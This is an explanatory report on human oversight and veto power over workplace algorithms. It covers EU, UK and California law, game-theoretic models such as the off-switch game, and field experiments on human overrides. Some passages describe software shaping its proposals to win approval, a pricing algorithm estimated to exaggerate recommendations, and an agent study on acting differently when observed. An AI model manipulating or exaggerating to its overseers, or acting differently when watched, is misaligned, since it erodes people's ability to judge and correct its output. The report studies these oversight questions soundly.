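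The delay matters because a directive binds governments first. In a country that has not yet written the directive into national law, a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private platform and must rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The CJEU can fine governments for such delays, but the money does not go to the workers. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers.

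### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers ordinary employers too. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes software that filters job applications, monitors and evaluates staff, influences promotion and dismissal, or allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the best shifts to the fastest sellers would probably count as high-risk, while one that matches staff availability to a customer forecast probably would not.

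The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds the system and the employer that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and veto that output in any particular situation by disregarding, overriding or reversing it. They must also be able to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it.

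Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system.

Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. An employer could let a high-risk system act while a trained manager monitors it, as long as the manager can step in. That arrangement could satisfy the AI Act, which mainly requires that a person be able to intervene. It could still break Article 22 of the GDPR if the system dismissed somebody whose case no human had considered, because the GDPR usually requires a person to have taken part in significant decisions.

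These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them for employment systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, an EU employer has no duty under the AI Act to give anyone the power to override a hiring program, although the GDPR still applies.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this part of the UK version by replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles were not yet in force in January 2026, but have since taken effect, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

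New rules have reversed the default in British data-protection law, which now generally allows software to make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits when it uses sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. The employer must inform the person, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Data-protection law alone would thus not stop a program in Britain from dismissing someone like Anna before any human was involved.

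The British statute at least includes a test for token human review. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The articles do not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which kinds of case count as meaningful involvement. The protection could therefore become stricter or looser without a new Act.

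California gives the fullest definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about hiring, work allocation, pay, promotion or dismissal. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If a person meets all three conditions, the rules do not apply. Otherwise, the business must give notice and let people opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The agency's regulations took effect at the start of 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

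California's legislature tried to go further in 2025, when it passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling its restrictions too broad and pointing to the privacy agency's new rules. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced another version, SB 947, in 2026.

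### What the rules share and what they leave undefined

The British text leaves the matter to ministers. The other rules require much the same of the person in charge, who must have the authority to change the result, enough knowledge to judge it, and the information to do so. A veto is enough to stop a dismissal but may not be enough for a pay cut, where the manager may want to set a different figure. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive both mention overriding.

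The rules agree less on what information the reviewer needs. California requires the reviewer to look at anything relevant beyond the software's output, and the Amsterdam court looked for evidence of contact with the driver. Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about understanding the system, but a manager who understands a rostering program perfectly may still not know why an employee missed three shifts.

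None of the rules specifies a minimum time per case, a daily limit on cases per person, or how often a genuine reviewer would be expected to disagree. A company could give a trained manager full authority, send them four hundred proposed decisions every morning, and appear to satisfy most of the wording. Only the Platform Work Directive comes close to limiting workloads, by requiring platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight, but it does not define "enough".

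## How much control does a veto give, and when is it worth having?

A manager with all the authority, training and information that these laws require can still make an automated system worse by blocking good decisions. Simple models from game theory and economics show how accurate the manager has to be before a veto improves results, and how little control a person has over a decision if they can only reject it.

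### A veto held by someone who is always right

The simplest model of a veto comes from research on AI safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that could take some action on a person's behalf. The action is worth U to the person, and U may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

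Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot built to serve a person has a reason to leave its off switch working. An employer can use the same calculation to work out what a veto is worth. Without a veto, the employer can let the system make every decision, for an average value of E[U], or do without the system, for a value of zero. The better of these is max(E[U], 0). If somebody who always knows a decision's value, U, can block the bad ones, each blocked decision is worth zero and the average rises to E[max(U, 0)].

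Suppose that 80% of a scheduling program's rosters are good, each worth €1,000 more to the shop than reusing last week's roster, and that 20% are bad, each worth €3,000 less. Without a veto, the program gains the shop an average of €200 per roster. A store manager who blocks every bad roster and no good one, reusing last week's roster each time, raises this to €800. If 30% of the rosters were bad, the program would lose the shop an average of €200 per roster without a veto, and the shop would be better off not using it. With the same manager, it would gain the shop €700.

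A veto of this kind never worsens the expected result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to free information, which cannot lower a rational person's expected result. The veto improves the expected result whenever the action could be either good or bad, even if the chance that it is bad is small.

The model assumes that the person knows exactly what the action is worth and always chooses accordingly, that reviewing carries no penalty, that the robot and the person have the same aims, and that they play only once. These are strong assumptions, and later researchers have relaxed each of them. For example, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions in which both asking and overseeing carry a penalty.

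The value of a veto depends most on how well the person chooses. If people pressed the off switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by following its own estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

They also model an adult who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from leaving the decision to the person is

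σ²r − |μ|k

Here k is the probability that the person reverses what the robot would have done based on its own estimate, and r measures how strongly the person's approval responds to a small rise in U. The veto is worth most when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices closely follow the action's value. When the action is almost certainly good, the veto can correct little, and a careless block loses a lot of value.

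### When the reviewer makes mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error. For example, the person may be good at approving good actions but poor at stopping bad ones, or the reverse. The paper's formula for the value of waiting leads to a simple rule for a manager's veto.

Let p be the share of the system's decisions that are bad, L the loss from a bad decision and G the gain from a good one. The manager's catch rate, h, is the share of bad decisions that the manager blocks. The false-block rate, f, is the share of good decisions that the manager wrongly blocks. Reviewing one decision costs c, and a blocked decision is worth zero. The average value of a decision is then

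- without the veto: (1 − p)G − pL
- with the veto: (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − h)L − c

The veto adds the difference between them, so it pays when

pLh > (1 − p)Gf + c

The left side is the loss the manager prevents. The right side is the gain the manager gives up by blocking good decisions, plus the cost of reviewing.

In the shop, L is 30 and G is 10. Suppose reviewing is free and the manager catches half of the bad rosters. The table shows how often the manager can block good rosters before the veto does more harm than good.

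| Share of rosters that are bad | Average value without a veto | Most that a perfect veto could add | The veto pays if the false-block rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 6 | 3 | 16.7% |
| 5% | 8 | 1.5 | 7.9% |
| 2% | 9.2 | 0.6 | 3.1% |

A better system therefore needs a more discerning reviewer. A bad roster loses three times what a good one gains, so the veto breaks even when the manager wrongly blocks three good rosters for every bad one caught. Suppose the manager catches half the bad rosters. If 200 out of 1,000 are bad, the manager catches 100 and can wrongly block up to 300 of the 800 good ones before the veto does net harm. If only 20 are bad, the manager catches 10 and can wrongly block no more than 30 of the 980 good ones. So the manager needs to be only 1.3 times as likely to block a bad roster as a good one when 20% of rosters are bad, but 16 times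 as likely when 2% are.

A software update that reduces the share of bad rosters can therefore turn a useful veto into a harmful one. A manager who blocks half of the bad rosters and a tenth of the good ones adds 2.2 per roster when 20% are bad. When 2% are bad, a manager who blocks at the same rates loses the shop about 0.7 per roster. Field experiments have measured whether real managers' vetoes help or harm.

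Reviewing also has a cost. At 2%, even a manager who never makes a mistake can add only 0.6 per roster, so a review that costs more than that isn't worth doing. Small costs also add up over a week of decisions.

The rule uses averages, which can hide differences between decisions. Suppose that half of the bad rosters lose 50 each and the other half lose 10 each. A manager who catches all the rosters that lose 50 and none of the others has a catch rate of 50%, and so does one who does the reverse, but the first prevents five times as much loss. The share of bad rosters may also vary. A program that fails in 2% of ordinary weeks might fail in 20% of holiday weeks, and the manager could then accept the ordinary rosters without review and check the holiday ones closely.

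The rule also compares the veto with letting the system run alone, which is the wrong comparison when the system does more harm than good. With the shop's figures, that happens when more than a quarter of the rosters are bad. If 30% are bad, a manager who catches half of them would satisfy the rule with a false-block rate of up to 64%, but the chain could still do better by scrapping the program. The program would be worth keeping only if the manager's false-block rate stayed below about 36%.

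Finally, L and G depend on what replaces a blocked roster. Suppose a veto leaves the shop with no roster, which is 25 worse than reusing last week's. A good roster is now worth 35 more than having none, and a bad one only 5 less. If 20% of rosters are bad and the manager catches half of those, the highest acceptable false-block rate falls from 37.5% to 1.8%. Preparing a usable fallback may therefore make the veto more worthwhile than training the manager would.

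### When the person and the system know different things

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. But a store manager who knows about a quarrel among the staff may not know why the program forecasts a quiet Saturday. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, a program that asks for approval every time can produce a worse result than one that asks only sometimes.

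In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, where it fails without doing damage. Running new code gains 5 on version 2.0 and loses 5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the system.

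If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average gain of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average gain is 1.75. The second approach does better because old code can do little harm, but a person on version 1.0 who cannot see which type of code it is would refuse it for fear of a crash. In this example, a veto over everything is worse than a veto over the risky cases, even though the person makes no mistakes given what they know.

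Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person has all of the assistant's information, and never needs to defer if it has all of the person's. So if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely decide. Between these extremes, the best joint strategy sometimes has the assistant ask less often even when the person is better informed. But the model assumes that the assistant's aims are exactly the person's, so it leaves out another reason for a company to make its software ask, which is doubt about whether the software has the right aims.

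### Take it or leave it

So far, the system has proposed what it would have done without a veto, but a proposer who expects a veto can plan for it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters either accept it or get a fallback budget that the official does not control. An official who wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

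The same reasoning applies to an executive with a veto over a price rise. Suppose a veto would mean no rise, the executive's ideal is 4%, and the supplier of the pricing service wants 10%. The executive judges every proposal by its distance from 4%, so a rise of 8% is as bad as none. The supplier proposes just under 8% and the executive accepts. If the executive could amend the proposal, the rise would be 4%.

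The veto has an effect, because without it the price would go up by 10%. But the executive never uses it, so a record of blocked proposals would be empty. The executive ends up barely better off than with no rise, and nearly all the benefit of the agreement goes to the supplier.

A better fallback would help the executive more. If prices went up by 3% after a veto, the supplier could get no more than 5%. Romer and Rosenthal find that the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the official can extract from them. Voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without their approval, because otherwise rejecting the budget would leave them with no service at all.

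The model covers a single vote in which the official knows the voters' preferences. A supplier that misjudges the executive may propose too much and get nothing. An executive with time to reject several proposals in a row can push the figure down, but a store manager who has to get a roster out on Thursday evening has little time to do that.

People who approve the work of AI agents can face the same kind of choice. In a negotiation recorded in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent agreed to a deal that gave the other side $43 and its own side $57, and then asked for approval. The party in the user's role approved because $57 was better than the $0 it would get from no deal. That party had already authorised the agent to give the other side $43 if it would not take $42. This earlier instruction probably shaped the deal more than the approval did, since the party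 would have approved almost any amount above $0.

### When software bargains

An ordinary scheduling program works out the roster that scores highest by its own measure and submits it regardless of who is reviewing it, so it is not a strategic proposer. In the pricing example, such a program would propose 10%, the executive would block it, and the price would stay the same.

A supplier can deliberately design software to make strategic proposals, adjusted to the way people respond. The same could happen unintentionally if developers train a program both to raise revenue and to have its proposals accepted, because the training would favour the most profitable proposal that managers let through.

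Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs of strategic proposals in hotel pricing. They studied millions of price recommendations that an independent company's algorithm made to managers at nine hotels. The managers could copy a recommended price, set their own or do nothing. The company and the hotels both gained from higher revenue, but changing a price took managers time, so they did it less often than the company would have liked. The company could prompt them to act by exaggerating how far a price should move. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the algorithm multiplied the change by about 1.2, so if a room's price needed to rise by €10, it would recommend a rise of around €12.

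The exaggeration was estimated with a model that assumes the company behaves strategically, rather than observed directly. The estimates range from 1.05 to 1.5 across the hotels. They are based partly on the fact that managers who set a price by hand moved it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, but managers who distrusted the algorithm for other reasons might have done the same.

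If the estimate is right, the need for approval distorted the proposals, because an algorithm that set prices directly would have no reason to exaggerate. Garcia and colleagues calculate that letting the algorithm decide would have improved pricing, but that about 80% of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often and only 10% from ending the exaggeration.

### Formal and real authority

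A right to amend is no use to a manager who doesn't know what to change. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with the right to overrule a subordinate will still approve the subordinate's proposal if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are reasonably close, because a choice made in ignorance could turn out far worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even if the boss is neither lazy nor deceived.

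Their model can also be used to work out what formal authority is worth. Suppose the best roster for the shop is worth 100. The program always finds the roster that is best by its own measure. That roster is also the shop's best 70% of the time and is worth nothing otherwise. In 10% of weeks, the manager has learned enough to know the best roster and can put it in place. In the other 90%, the manager does best to accept the program's roster. The average value is 73, compared with 70 if the program had the final say.

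The manager's full formal authority is therefore worth 3 per roster, before counting the time spent finding things out. It changes the result only when the manager knows the answer and the program has chosen differently, which happens in 3% of weeks. A bare veto would add nothing here, because blocking a worthless roster would leave the shop with no roster, which is also worth nothing.

Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including a boss with too many responsibilities and decisions too urgent to investigate. Both apply to a store manager who gets the roster during the Thursday rush and to a Nevada referee who has five minutes for each ruling.

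One of the main arguments for giving up formal authority is that human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them, so the boss can gain by promising not to interfere. This argument applies poorly to software. A program's forecasts do not get worse because a manager blocks its rosters, although the people who maintain it may become discouraged.

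Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement very like a veto by exception. The subordinate starts without approval, and the boss can stop the work later, but stopping it does some harm. The boss therefore steps in only when letting the work continue would do more harm. Suppose that withdrawing a published roster does 15 units of harm, because staff have already made plans. The manager will withdraw a roster that is 30 units worse than the alternative but leave one that is 10 units worse. As Saturday approaches and more people arrange childcare, withdrawing the roster does more harm, so the manager will correct fewer errors.

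Garcia and colleagues apply this distinction to the hotels and conclude that the algorithm had real authority, because processing information was so much harder for the managers. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases. The figure rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price, so managers were least likely to set their own price when the proposed change was largest. They did keep some control by letting many recommendations pass without acting on them. They changed the price of a given room about once a month, while the algorithm revised its recommendation four times as often.

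An employer's own rules can also move real authority to a system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, raises the possibility that a machine's output gains authority through delegation and organisational rules. For example, if head office asked store managers to explain every roster they blocked but none they accepted, the managers would keep their formal veto but have a good reason not to use it.

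A manager can gain real authority without a change in the rules by learning more from sources other than the program. In the example above, a manager who knew the best roster in half the weeks instead of a tenth would add 15 per roster instead of 3. An hour talking to staff before the roster arrives could give the manager more control than a wider formal power to overrule it.

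## Do human overrides make decisions better or worse?

In most field studies, people who overrule an algorithm get worse results on average than the algorithm would have alone. But some overrides help a great deal, and researchers can partly predict which ones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns software that forecasts sales or scores people, and very little concerns language models.

The effect of an override is hard to measure because a manager who changes a price sees how the product sells at the new price but not how it would have sold at the old one. Comparing overridden products with the rest doesn't solve this, because managers pick unusual products to override. The cleanest method is to let managers override as usual and ignore some of their overrides at random. A trial that only compares people with and without a tool can't separate the effect of their judgement from that of the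 tool, a problem that *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) raises about software for college advisers.

### Two experiments at Zalando

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked overrides at random at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers. Every week, Zalando's software forecasts how many units of each product would sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. A second program picks the discounts, from 0 to 70%, that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The resulting prices apply by default, but category managers, who each look after a range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override them. At the time, overridden prices made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

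The managers could only lower a price, and they always set the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approved the discounts country by country, in batches that could contain thousands of products, and looked only at the overall level of discounting.

Zalando did not want to risk much money on the first experiment, so it tested only overrides that it expected to do badly. Its software predicted the profit margin for each override at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Zalando then selected the half in which the manager's price did worst relative to the algorithm's, which covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, it blocked these overrides in a random selection of product groups without telling the category managers.

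The second experiment covered the whole assortment, about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, regardless of its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking overrides affected revenue and profit in both experiments.

| Products compared | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to do badly | −60% | +237% |
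| Second experiment: all products, overridden or not | −3.7% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: overridden products only | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| – the half of these overrides predicted to do worse | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| – the half predicted to do better | −51% | −32% |

The 237% rise in profit looks more dramatic than it is because these products earned little under the managers' prices. Huelden and colleagues split the products into two groups by predicted quality and found that one group was losing money.

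Blocking all overrides reduced revenue from the products that managers had discounted. Huelden and colleagues write that it reduced revenue overall, but the fall across the whole assortment was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest result of the second experiment (last row) is that blocking managers' better overrides cut the profit on those products by about a third.

The two experiments agree less well on the effect of blocking the bad overrides. Profit rose sharply in the first experiment but by only 11% in the second, with a margin of error from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 30%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance to a smaller sample. However, the estimate is also much lower, perhaps because the first experiment's percentage gain was measured from such a small base.

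Much of the harm from overrides probably comes from managers applying the same discount in every country. A manager who sees a jacket selling badly in one country lowers its price in all of them, including those where it is selling well. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries.

Zalando's own forecasts could identify the good overrides, yet the algorithm had set different prices. Huelden and colleagues believe this was because the algorithm had safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which a manager's override could break. If they are right, the managers helped partly by allowing bigger discounts that the forecasts already supported, and an override can be valuable even when the manager has no information that the system lacks.

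In his online *Portfolio*, Tobias Huelden describes a guardrail he later developed, which uses software to check discounts set by the people who oversee the software. The guardrail also allowed different prices in different markets.

Two weeks may be too short to show the full effect of a fashion discount, since a discount in May may avoid a deeper one in August. Overrides also change the sales data from which an algorithm learns, according to a theoretical model summarised in CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), and neither experiment ran long enough to measure that. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. Their paper has apparently not yet been published in a journal; *CV Tobias Felix Werner* lists it as submitted.

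### What the person knows

An American car-parts retailer provides better evidence on private information, meaning facts that the person has and the system lacks. Its software flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, based on local car registrations, weather and each part's history. Its merchants, the head-office buyers who choose the stock, could veto a removal, and did so for more than half of the flagged parts. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, had the retailer ignore these vetoes in randomly selected stores for 12 months.

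The merchants' vetoes reduced profitability by 5.77%. But for parts in their growth stage, which were new to the market, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline.

The software has no sales history for a new part. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers learn early which parts are in demand. The merchants find out by talking to them. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the sales history probably contains most of what a supplier could tell them, yet the merchants vetoed removals of those parts too.

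*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the stocking algorithm, but the algorithm still worked out how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher than under full automation. Merchants may do better when they correct an input they know something about than when they reject the final decision. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

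Even a merchant with useful knowledge can make a forecast worse by overreacting. Suppose the program forecasts sales of 50 brake discs when the true figure will be 60. A merchant who hears from a supplier that demand is rising, and raises the forecast to 75, has moved it in the right direction but left it further from the truth. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues expresses this as a general condition. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

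var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The second term is the variance that the changes add. The third is negative when the changes tend to go in the opposite direction to the algorithm's errors. Leaving aside any constant bias, the changes improve the forecast only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). The changes at this chain met that condition, as the second term added 2,361 to the variance and the third removed 4,130. Accuracy again improved mostly for new products. The average squared error fell by about 60% for growth-stage products and hardly changed for established ones.

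People can also notice a system's errors without knowing anything about how it works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a call about possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the family. For some of the highest-risk cases, a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval. For a time, a software fault made some of the records appear as zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores, though the errors were usually small.

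In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required the supervisor's approval. The workers had the caller's account and could look at the family's records themselves, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had only the control room's misleading instruments.

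The fault was an accident, not a designed experiment, and moving closer to the correct score does not necessarily protect more children. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova add that racial and socioeconomic disparities were much smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, also found that an algorithm can improve decisions when workers do not follow its predictions by rote.

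### Which cases people choose

Private information helps only if people override in the cases where they have it. At one parts retailer, managers overrode the stocking program about 48% of the time, according to FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. They are unlikely to have had special knowledge about nearly half the products. They made the right call in 53% of all decisions, including both the recommendations they accepted and those they changed.

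The merchants' forecast adjustments at the spare-parts chain helped overall, but they covered too many products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the chain's 17,476 products by how much profit margin each had brought in the year before. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the net gain from the adjustments, and the top fifth for 97%. In the bottom half, the adjustments made no measurable difference or reduced profit. Yet among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of the low-margin ones and 82% of the high-margin ones. By reviewing only the top fifth, they could have kept nearly all the gain and avoided most of the work.

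Whether an override helps depends partly on its direction. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, especially if the cut was large. People probably raise forecasts partly out of hope, whereas a planner who cuts one sharply is more likely to have heard specific bad news, such as the loss of a customer. A company could therefore reasonably ask for evidence before accepting an increase and let large cuts through more easily.

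In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. This makes sense if a middling score adds little to what caseworkers already know. But it also means the tool provides almost no check on their judgement in those cases.

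### Who does the overriding

Whether overrides improve or worsen decisions can depend on who makes them. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and introduced a job test at different times across 131 locations. The test scored applicants, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

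*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates economics papers, judges hires by how long they stayed in the job. At the firms that recorded hourly output, hiring against the test was not associated with higher output, which suggests that managers were not accepting shorter stays in return for better work. It is harder to rule out that managers who ignore the test may also be the kind of boss people leave, since nobody assigned the exceptions at random.

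The best evidence on how individuals differ comes from American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes free until trial. In one large city, a risk-assessment program predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look worse simply for releasing more people.

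Angelova and colleagues estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by looking at similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could make this comparison because cases were assigned to judges almost at random.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, notes that the sample was only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. Six people are enough to show that a person can improve on the program, but too few to establish firmly what makes someone good at overriding it.

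The better judges overrode the program about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the program did not have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, which did not reduce misconduct.

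Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the judges, using only the information the program had. The better judges did better than the model's imitation of them, so they must have been using something outside the data. The weaker judges did worse than their imitations, so they would have got better results if software had applied their usual habits consistently.

Consistency can matter more than private information in business too. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built a model of each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. When salespeople saw their own model's recommended prices in a field experiment, profits rose, even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information. A related thesis, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, found that human judgement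 was still better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, which, like new car parts, have little past data.

To give the power to override only to people who use it well, an organisation has to compare their results with those the system would have produced, rather than go by their experience or how often they override. The comparison needs enough decisions to rule out luck, which a bail judge makes but a manager who hires four people a year does not.

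### Laboratory experiments and language models

Laboratory experiments can test people and AI separately as well as together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments mostly tested a person's power to depart from the AI's advice.

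On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which statisticians usually call small. It was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, in favour of people working with AI, but this could have been chance.

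The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

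This counts against keeping a human veto to improve decisions, since organisations mostly automate tasks that software does better. But in tasks like these, the person and the AI look at the same review or photograph. The person lacks the kind of extra information a merchant gets from talking to a supplier, which was people's main advantage in the field experiments.

In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, which gave them 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but they checked only small samples of the agents' work. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results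 were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments might explain this.

The update does not examine vetoes or overrides separately. Because it includes only peer-reviewed work, many of its experiments probably used weaker models than those of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes for people to catch, so letting people make the final decision may now reduce decision quality more in tasks where they have no extra information.

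No one yet appears to have run a field experiment that randomly blocks people's overrides of a language model. A company could easily run one on prices or stock. Running one on dismissals or job applications would be much harder to justify, because randomly ignoring a manager's decision means letting the software decide alone, which would normally breach Article 22 of the GDPR. This may be one reason the cleanest evidence concerns dresses and car parts, while the evidence on decisions about people mostly comes from comparing one decision-maker with another.

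## Why do people with a veto let mistakes through, and what helps?

People with a veto let some mistakes through because they don't notice them, and others because they notice but decide not to act. Training may help a manager spot a bad roster, but it does little to help a manager who has already spotted it and expects trouble for objecting.

### Noticing a mistake and acting on it

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to separate the two problems. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a system's errors from its correct decisions. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence.

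Researchers can calculate sensitivity from the catch rate, h, and the false-block rate, f. In the simplest version of the theory, each roster gives the manager an impression of how wrong it looks, and the manager blocks it if the impression passes a threshold. Bad rosters look worse on average, but some good ones look bad too. If the impressions of both kinds follow normal distributions with the same spread, sensitivity is

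d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 10% becomes −1.28).

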